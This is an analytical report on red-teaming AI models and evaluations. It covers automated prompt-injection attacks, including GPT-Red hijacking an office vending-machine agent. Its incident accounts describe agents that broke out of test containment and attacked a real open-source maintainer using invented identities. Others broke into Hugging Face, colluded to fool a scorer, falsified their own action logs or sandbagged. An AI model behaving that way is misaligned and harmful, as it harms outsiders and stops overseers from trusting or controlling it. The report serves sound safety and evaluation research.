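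Some of that lead probably came from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not specially trained to attack, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its attempts on the target first. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human red-teamers, who may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. In this test, OpenAI supplied the scenarios and the goals.

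After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also successfully attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says new safeguards are in testing.

The most common fault of automated search is finding the same weakness repeatedly. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem when they trained an attacking model against a single target, and using many targets helped. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left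 agents easier to hijack. A red team that reports 5,000 successes should also report how many different weaknesses they represent, because the system's owner may have only three to fix.

Each automated attempt takes little computing power, so automated search works well for trying thousands of variations and for repeating a test on every new version. Building the attacker can take far more. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally. Most other red teams will have to run an ordinary model in a loop, which may find far fewer weaknesses. In OpenAI's own comparison on ten tests of data theft, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tests but stopped making progress on the harder ones.

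OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model resisted every human attack in a collection from the 2025 competition, and the one apparent exception was a scoring error. This is a good result, but people had written those attacks for older models. CAISI's exercise with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that new attacks written for GPT-5.6 could succeed much more often.

### Transcript and infrastructure review

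Transcript reviewers can find weaknesses without attacking the evaluation themselves, because models have already attacked it in earlier runs. They look for invalid runs, in which the model saw the answer, the scorer accepted something that wasn't a solution, or a technical fault decided the result. Each invalid run gives the red team a hypothesis to test on other tasks.

Reviewers first write down what would make a run invalid. An AI model then goes through all the transcripts and marks suspicious passages, which people check. People should also read some transcripts in which the model marked nothing, to find what it overlooks. CAISI built a tool of this kind for its search for cheating. AISI has released two open-source tools. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts, and Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what needs a closer look, and check their interpretation against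 the transcript. Checking against the transcript is valuable because an AI model's summary of a long run can be wrong.

Transcript review finds faults that models actually exploit, and its results are easy to explain to the evaluation's owner. It can't find a fault that no model has exploited yet, or anything missing from the logs. The hours people spend on checking cost much more than the computing. Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators standardise what agents may use on each benchmark, which would save some of this time by settling in advance what counts as cheating.

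**AISI's search of its own platform.** Infrastructure review examines the computers, accounts and permissions that evaluations depend on. In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week exercise in which staff used several leading models to look for misconfigurations in AISI's research platform. They worked on a separate copy that held no real data, but their findings also applied to the live platform. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other researchers' data, login credentials or wider permissions.

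AISI tried three approaches:

- A commercial coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses.
- An autonomous agent, starting with a researcher's access, tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.
- A security researcher worked with a model, approved each of its actions and followed up the best leads by hand.

Reading the source code was the easiest approach to start and produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" weaknesses. An experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were compromises AISI had made deliberately. Sorting through the reports took so much of the senior engineers' time that this approach needed the most human effort of the three.

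The other two approaches both found a serious misconfiguration that AISI had not known about. It let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. Those figures exclude the two weeks of staff time, which must have cost far more.

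Both successful approaches included attempts on a running system. Someone has to confirm a weakness reported from source code, whereas an agent that reaches the forbidden data confirms its finding by doing so, although a person still has to judge how serious it is.

The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring, because the copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, and a more advanced one correctly flagged some of it. AISI has fixed the misconfiguration and plans to repeat the exercise as models change. The exercise did not test whether AISI's evaluations were scored correctly, which would have needed a different threat model.

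### Why success rates often can't be compared

Since CAISI's 81% figure, several exercises, including the Gray Swan competition, have measured how often attackers can hijack newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a Gray Swan benchmark, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also gives figures.

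| Source | Model | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The best new attack by experts | 81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Every attempt by the public | 0.5% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.5 | One "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.5 | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test, averaged | 3.77% |

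The three figures for Opus 4.5 range from 0.5% to 63%, but they could all be correct because they measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing the two-year survival rate on one drug with the three-year survival rate on another.

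The success rate of attacks in a red-teaming competition depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants in Gray Swan's competition could try an attack and look at the reply before deciding whether to submit it. They submitted 67,634 attacks, about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successful attacks were 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts.

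**How many tries each attacker gets.** A small chance of success per try adds up, as with the messages in Gray Swan's November contest. An attack with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had given one attack method that many tries at each question and its rival only one. The study reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for the second. It concluded that the first was more effective, but the figures can't establish that.

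This arithmetic can't convert between the success rate per attempt and the rate over many attempts, because attempts are rarely independent. If they were, a 4.7% chance per attack would give a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attacks, but the benchmark recorded 63% for Opus 4.5. Some scenarios probably resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly. Similarly, when CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to only 80%. A red team therefore has to make repeated attempts to find out what a persistent attacker could do.

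**Who judges success.** The measured rate also depends on the judge's mistakes. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the first system, but recognises 90% and miscounts 30% on the second.

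Judges that mistake failed attacks for successes distort results most when real successes are rare. If attacks truly succeed 0.5% of the time and the judge counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. A small difference in measured rates between two robust models may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to the models.

The test questions can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten questions that one study had used as examples of forbidden political requests. They judged that only one was clearly forbidden under OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, yet a model that answered them helpfully would have looked unsafe.

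Success rates from the same exercise are much safer to compare than rates from different ones, provided that each system faces the same attacks and number of tries, and that the judge is the same or equally accurate. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red under these conditions against a series of OpenAI models, and its success rate fell with each one, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. That is decent evidence of progress, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and a different attacker might see a smaller improvement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is also more robust against hijacking, but the two results don't show which company's model is harder to hijack.

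Many red teams don't need to measure a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can be valuable just for showing that a failure is possible. The owner of the broken scorer in the hacking test can start repairing it after one confirmed attempt, without knowing whether it fails 5% or 50% of the time.

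## How realistic a test should be, and how it is contained

Testers learn more from an attack that resembles a real one, but a realistic attack can reach people who never agreed to take part. This happened in two sets of tests in July 2026, one at AISI and one at OpenAI. Both organisations had switched off safeguards to see everything the models could do. AISI had also given its agents access to the open internet, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off it.

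### The argument for realism

The argument is that real attackers have tools and internet access, and that safeguards can hide what a model can do. If so, a test that withholds the tools or leaves the safeguards on will understate the risk, and a developer may release a dangerous model because of a low score.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and AISI's *Incident Report* gives it as a reason for leaving internet access on. The agents also needed to download software for their task, but an evaluator can supply that from a local copy. Internet access also lets an agent reach people outside the test. A professional security tester with the same access normally understands that a stranger's project isn't part of the exercise and is bound by a contract, but an agent may have neither that understanding nor a contract. The premise is therefore a good reason to give an agent an attacker's tools,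 but a weaker reason to let it contact anyone an attacker could.

The second premise is also sound. If a filter blocks hacking requests during a test, a skilled model gets a low score, which is misleading once somebody gets past the filter. People do get past filters, as about a quarter of the participants in Gray Swan's November contest did. But the same filter may also stop an agent from attacking an outsider during the test. Anthropic studied in depth three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cyber tests, and found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.

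The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't settle whether to run the test. An understated risk may lead to harm later, but a test on the open internet can immediately harm people who gain nothing from the result. The argument for realism is strongest when a decision depends on knowing the worst a model could do and no safer test would reveal it.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with one it already used. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI says open internet access and disabled filters were common practice.

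In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions outside the test's scope on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would have no incidents in nine runs about 39% of the time, so their zero incident counts are weak evidence about any one of them.

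In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who found the code suspicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

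One agent also left public offers to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. So the runs were not independent, and a later agent's score could partly reflect an earlier agent's work. AISI had allowed live internet access in order to make the measurement more accurate, but that access also introduced a new source of error.

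The agent's unsanctioned activity started on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice it until the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself as it ran, and the alert came only because the agent had used an unusual route. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

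AISI attributes the incident to several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. Nobody had told them to avoid using the internet this way or to leave real people alone. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

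Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the outcome was "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters, but AISI had not anticipated how far the agents would go. Willison's criticism of the set-up is fair, though most runs under the same conditions went as AISI intended. AISI describes the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to reveal "in a controlled evaluation". However, AISI had very little control over what agents did outside its own network, where the people at risk were.

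### What the follow-up found about the model's reasons

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether that was an honest mistake. The study restarted the task from just before the model submitted its malicious code, using a simulated internet so that nobody could be hurt.

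On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers first removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary. They then added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. At each level they ran the task 25 times, and separately asked the model about the situation.

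With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking at about the same rate, and with all 16 clarifications it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the explicit order reduced attacks far more than the factual clarifications had. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%, which is too high for a rule that protects strangers.

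The model's arguments that the maintainer was fake were often poor. The most common was that the maintainer seemed to use an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers do too. Another was that the exercise must be solvable, so the attack must be the intended solution. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task.

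That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It relies heavily on what the model wrote, which may not reflect what caused its actions, and the researchers had no detailed information about its training. Results for other models also depended on what the models were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said a real person would be harmed. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three still showed clear evidence of a gap between their answers and their behaviour.

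Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's study. Anthropic had already reached a similar view of four earlier incidents, in which its models were told they had no internet access but a configuration error gave them access. It first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

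A red team therefore can't dismiss a model's behaviour just because the model first wrote "this is only a simulation". Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI turned off its usual filters and used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. To contain the tests, it ran the agents in isolated environments and supplied their software through an internal service, as an evaluator might do to avoid giving agents open internet access. Agents found flaws in that service and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

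METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents came to carry out an attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the first to look for a way to cheat had a task that had mistakenly been made impossible. The agents shared methods, divided up the work and recruited others, and about 700 joined the attack.

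They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. They had found a general way to cheat within hours, but believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers and disqualify them. Much of their later effort, including the attack on an outside company, went into getting round that check. METR believes that OpenAI had never built it, so the simple cheat would have worked.

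Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard to fool the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. The cases the investigators saw were small trials, but a monitor that relied on those transcripts would have been reading false information.

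The investigation was independent within limits. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The broad account is probably sound, but the exact counts are less certain.

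Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI, which was running the test, did. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

### Whether anyone had tested the boundary

The boundary around OpenAI's tests had already failed. By 26 May, agents in a training run had used a flaw in the same software service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it shouldn't have had. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced it to the evaluation, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next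 day, agents began getting out again through a different flaw.

OpenAI's account of those weeks mentions no red-team exercise against the boundary, either before the first failure or after the repair. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope of METR's investigation, so neither account shows whether a red team missed the weakness or never looked for it.

A retest after the repair might still have missed the second flaw, which nobody knew about. But a red team can test containment without finding every flaw. It can assume that one part has failed, give itself the access an agent would then have, and check what else would stop the agent. That assumption would have been reasonable after the same service had failed twice in six weeks.

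AISI's case is different because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. The separation between the agents and AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break it. The *Incident Report* describes no earlier exercise to find out what an agent might do to outsiders with the access it had. Also in July, AISI searched its research platform for misconfigurations, but it was checking whether one researcher's account could reach another's data, so the search would not have shown what an agent might do to outsiders.

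Anthropic is more explicit about what it had left out. Its testing before release had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the rules. The open connection was easier to find, because anyone who tried to load an outside web page from inside the test would have discovered it. Finding the consequences afterwards took much more work. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, and the company later extended the search to 481 million.

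### Safeguards on or off

A test with safeguards off measures the model rather than the product, so a developer that wants to know how much protection the safeguards add also needs a result with them on. In that second test, someone has to try hard to get past the safeguards. Otherwise, a filter that stops only undisguised requests will seem to remove most of the danger.

Replaying old transcripts can answer part of the question without a new attack. Anthropic checked its protections against the incidents this way. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main incidents. New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also treated the model's claims about a simulation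 as true. Replays can't show what the model would have tried next if something had blocked it.

An evaluator can switch off the developer's filters and still use protections of its own. It could block actions aimed at outsiders while letting the agent attack anything inside the test range, and the score would still reflect the model's skill against the intended target. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

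### Simulated or live services

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges that resembled the July test, several times each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
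|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

(For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the last column comes from 100 separate runs.)

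The researchers already knew what to look for, so they could reproduce the dangerous behaviour in simulation, with far more runs than the live test and without endangering anyone. Simulations are good for measuring how often a known failure happens and for comparing models under the same conditions. Testing on a live service is more likely to reveal a failure that nobody thought to simulate, but that is a poor reason to expose strangers to an agent.

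Several of these rates are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra usually recognised that its tools were fake, so 32% may overstate how often it would attack a real person. The rates for newer Anthropic models may be misleadingly low, because those models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested, and may have held back as a result. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for stopping, so GPT-5.5's rate might rise above 0% in an environment where an attack is easier to carry out.

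A test on live services shows what a model does when its actions have real consequences, but the model may still believe they are simulated. Mythos 5 was on the real internet in July and still wrote that its targets were simulated. OpenAI has reported that models suspect a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes access that an evaluator gives on purpose from access left open by mistake. The difference matters for assigning blame, but someone outside the test faces the same agent either way. A red team should therefore check whether a supposedly simulated service is actually cut off from outside systems, as well as whether it looks real.

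### What the red team knows

A red team that starts with no inside information shows what an outsider could find in the time available. If it finds nothing, the design may be strong, or the team may have spent its time learning how the system works. A team with the source code, the scoring rules and the alert thresholds can search further in the same time. Its findings show more of the weaknesses that exist, but they are less useful for judging how easily an outsider would discover one.

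An agent under test often falls somewhere between the two. The agents in the OpenAI tests had read the public ExploitGym paper and got their false idea of the scorer from it. A red team that attacks an evaluation based on a published benchmark should have at least the published documents, because the model may have them too.

Giving a red team full knowledge of a system can also hide a danger. A team that knew how OpenAI's scorer worked would have used the simple cheat, reported it and stopped. It would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face for clues about a check that didn't exist. One remedy is to have some of the team work from public information before seeing the design, and to record what they wrongly believe as well as what they break. Another is to give the whole design to a second group, so that the system isn't judged secure just because the first team lacked the information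 to break it.

### Whether to warn the staff who watch

An exercise that staff know is coming can test whether alerts fire, whether the right people receive them and whether the stop procedure works, but not whether anyone would notice on an ordinary day or what they would decide. OpenAI's alert of 27 June reached people who investigated it and correctly found the source, but the evaluation continued. An announced drill would probably have missed that weakness, because staff who know they are meant to stop the run will stop it.

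An unannounced exercise tests that decision, but staff may respond as they would to a real emergency. During its July incident, AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models, which would be a very disruptive response to a drill. A few people outside the monitoring team therefore need to know about the exercise, have the authority to end it, and be able to prove that it is authorised. They also need to be able to distinguish the red team's activity from a real incident that happens at the same time, since staff who learn of the exercise may assume it caused every alert.

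It is better to warn staff before the first test of a new shutdown procedure, when a mistake could damage other work. Once the procedure works, only an unannounced test can measure how long staff take to notice and act. Neither kind of test justifies involving outsiders without their consent. The open-source maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code was not warned and was not part of the evaluation, but the outcome depended on their judgement.

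## How often red teams find weaknesses that are there

A red team that reports 30 weaknesses may have found nearly all of them or only a small part. Its recall is the share of the weaknesses present that it finds:

recall = weaknesses found ÷ weaknesses present

A red team's report gives the number of weaknesses the team found, but not the number that exist. A team that finds 30 of a system's 300 weaknesses has a recall of 10%, while a team that finds 8 of 10 has a recall of 80%, although its shorter report looks less impressive.

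Counts of faults are also hard to compare over time. If a team finds 30 faults in an evaluation in spring and 12 in autumn, the owners may have repaired it well, or the team may have had less time or fewer new ideas. The count also depends on whether the team treats near-identical attacks as one finding or many.

Recall only makes sense relative to a threat model, because a team hired to hijack an agent hasn't failed if it overlooks a broken scorer. It also counts every fault equally. A team that finds 18 of 20 faults has 90% recall even if one of the two it missed would let an agent escape its test environment, so it's worth calculating recall separately for serious faults.

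To estimate recall, an organiser needs some information about the faults the team missed. They can get this information by planting faults or sending in a second team.

### Planting faults

A seeded fault is a weakness that the organiser of a red-team exercise plants without telling the team. In an evaluation pipeline, the organiser might plant a scorer that passes an empty answer, a task with no solution, a tool that leaves no trace in the logs, or an alert that goes to a mailbox nobody reads. The organiser knows how many faults it planted and can count how many the team reports.

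If the team finds 14 of the 20 faults, its estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. A team that finds only half of such faults on average might therefore get the same result by luck. The calculation treats the 20 faults as independent trials. If finding one fault leads the team straight to four others, there are effectively fewer than 20 trials, and the interval should be wider.

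The organiser can then estimate how many real faults are left. Suppose the same team also reports 21 faults that nobody planted. If it finds real faults as easily as planted ones, those 21 are about 70% of the real faults, so there are about 30 in total and about 9 are still unfound. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives a total of about 25 or 44, with about 4 or 23 unfound. That range is a little too narrow, because chance also affects how many real faults the team finds.

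Planting more faults gives a more precise estimate. Finding 70 of 100 narrows the interval to about 60% to 78%. But few pipelines have room for 100 believable faults, and someone has to make, record and remove each one. Splitting a small set by type doesn't help much. If 5 of the 20 faults are in the scoring and the team finds all 5, its recall for scoring faults could still be as low as 57%.

**Whether planted faults resemble real ones** matters more than how many there are. Organisers can plant only the kinds of fault they know about, and the red team probably knows about them too. Booz Allen is a consultancy that scores AI models on hacking. In its report *The Offensive Frontier*, the easy test is to find planted vulnerabilities in a small section of code, and the difficult test is to find new ones in a large section. The amount of code explains some of the difference in difficulty, but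 probably not all of it.

If the team in the example finds 70% of planted faults but only 30% of real ones, the 21 real faults it found are out of a total of 70. The team would have missed 49 real faults, but the organiser would think it had missed 9.

One improvement is to plant faults that have occurred before. For example, an organiser could copy another benchmark and give it a scorer as strict about decimal places as CORE-Bench's was. Such faults would be realistic, but people have already managed to find them, so recall measured on them probably overstates the share of unfamiliar faults a red team would find.

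A poor result is therefore easier to interpret than a good one. If a team misses half of a set of planted faults that were fairly easy to find, it has probably missed at least as large a share of the real ones. Planted faults also help compare two teams or methods, since both can be tested on the same 20.

### Sending in a second team

Two red teams can estimate how many faults a system has the way biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the whole population they marked. The method works for red teams if they examine the same version of the system and don't talk to each other.

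Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, of which 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so its recall seems to be about 50%. If its 10 findings are half of the total, there are 20 weaknesses. The general formula gives the same answer:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different weaknesses, so about 4 of an estimated 20 remain. Because the numbers are small, the margin of error on that total is wide, about 6 either way by a standard approximation. The total can't be less than the 16 already found, so the plausible range is about 16 to 25.

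The estimate also depends on which findings the organiser treats as the same. One team might write that the scorer accepts a crashed server as a pass, and the other that the scorer never checks how the server went down. If the organiser counts these as two weaknesses, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimated total rises from 20 to 24. Someone who understands the system should match the findings, preferably before calculating the estimate.

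The estimate is too low when both teams find the same easy faults. Suppose a system has 40 faults, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones.

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Each team finds, on average | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Both teams find, on average | 6.4 | 0.3 | 6.7 |

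The formula gives 11 × 11 ÷ 6.7, or about 18. The teams have found about 15 different faults between them, so the organiser concludes that about 3 remain, when about 25 do. The organiser also estimates each team's recall at about 61%, when it is less than 28%. These counts are close to the 12, 10 and 6 in the first example, so the organiser can't tell from the counts alone which situation applies.

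In general, let *p* be the first team's chance of finding a particular fault and *q* the second team's chance of finding the same one. If *N* faults are present, the estimate comes out at roughly

*N* × (average of *p*) × (average of *q*) ÷ (average of *p* × *q*)

When the faults that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other, the average of *p* × *q* is larger than the product of the two averages, and the estimate falls below *N*. In the example, it is 45% of *N*. Training in the same way or using the same tools is enough to cause this, even if the teams don't copy from each other.

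AI red teams may be especially prone to this, because two runs of one model have the same training. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since different models found the same loopholes in CVE-Bench.

The formula can also overestimate the number of faults if the organiser divides the work between the teams, though dividing it is a sensible way to find more of them. If one team examines the scoring and the other examines the logs, they will have few findings in common. With 12 and 10 findings and only 1 shared, the formula gives a total of 120, mostly because the teams looked in different places.

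Similar teams are more common than teams told to search in different places, so it is usually safest to treat the two-team figure as a minimum. The organiser can still use that minimum. If two good teams each find about 10 serious faults and only 2 are the same, there are probably many more, and the system isn't ready.

### Auditing games

Researchers have also run auditing games, in which they train a hidden fault into an AI model and test whether other people can find it.

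*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes an early test of whether red teams can find a weakness known to be there. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of giving answers that it believed the scoring models used in training would rate highly, even when those answers were no use to the person asking. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all of them found it. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

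Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too small a sample to estimate recall in general reliably. The comparison between levels of access is more useful, although only one team had no access, and it could have failed for other reasons. The game also included no harmless model, so a team couldn't lose by being too suspicious.

AISI designed its own game to include that risk. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which investigators had to pick out the sandbagging models from a group that included harmless ones. In the study, the "red team" built the models and the "blue team" investigated them. Because the investigators did the job that a red team does elsewhere in this subject, "builders" and "auditors" are clearer names here.

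**How the game worked.** Each side had three or four people. For the final game, the builders prepared five models and chose five sets of tests, which covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses. Two of the models were sandbagging, Cedar on most of the tests and Oak only on the hacking puzzles.

The builders trained both models to do worse unless the input contained a secret trigger. To make the right answer certain, they required each model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the trigger than without it. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had to score no more than 5 points below the models they were made from. The builders also gave some of the models, including harmless ones, odd habits to confuse the auditors, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

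The auditors had the weights of all five models. For comparison, they also had a weaker model that they knew was honest. They didn't know how the builders had trained the models. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to every harmless one, with evidence that a referee could follow.

In the first phase they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In the second phase they could also train the models. An easier trial game with five different models came before both phases.

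| Round | Time allowed | Sandbagging models caught | Harmless models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, first phase | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, second phase | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase of the final game and two in the second. Accusing all five without examining them would have been right for two models, and accusing none would have been right for three.

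Recall was one out of two in every round, but the number of false alarms varied widely. The auditors made no false accusations in the trial, and they accused every harmless model in the first phase of the final game. Recall therefore has to be reported together with false alarms. A team can always reach a recall of 100% by calling everything a fault, which leaves someone else to separate the real faults from the false alarms.

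In the first phase, the auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and changing prompts. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar, which the builders had trained to answer like a weaker model, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In a real assessment, they would have approved a model that was hiding its abilities and rejected three that weren't.

Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model, padded to look larger, but the auditors put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. They expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities because the rules rewarded confidence, but the auditors had still picked the wrong models.

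The auditors accused Oak, but partly for the wrong reason. They were most suspicious, at 92%, of its results on a reasoning test, where it was performing normally. They put the probability at 75% for the hacking puzzles, where it really was sandbagging. Oak counts as a success if the auditors only had to identify which models were sandbagging, but their estimates would have led an organiser to look for the problem in the wrong test first. Similarly, a team looking for planted faults could correctly report that "the scorer is unreliable" without finding the scorer's actual fault.

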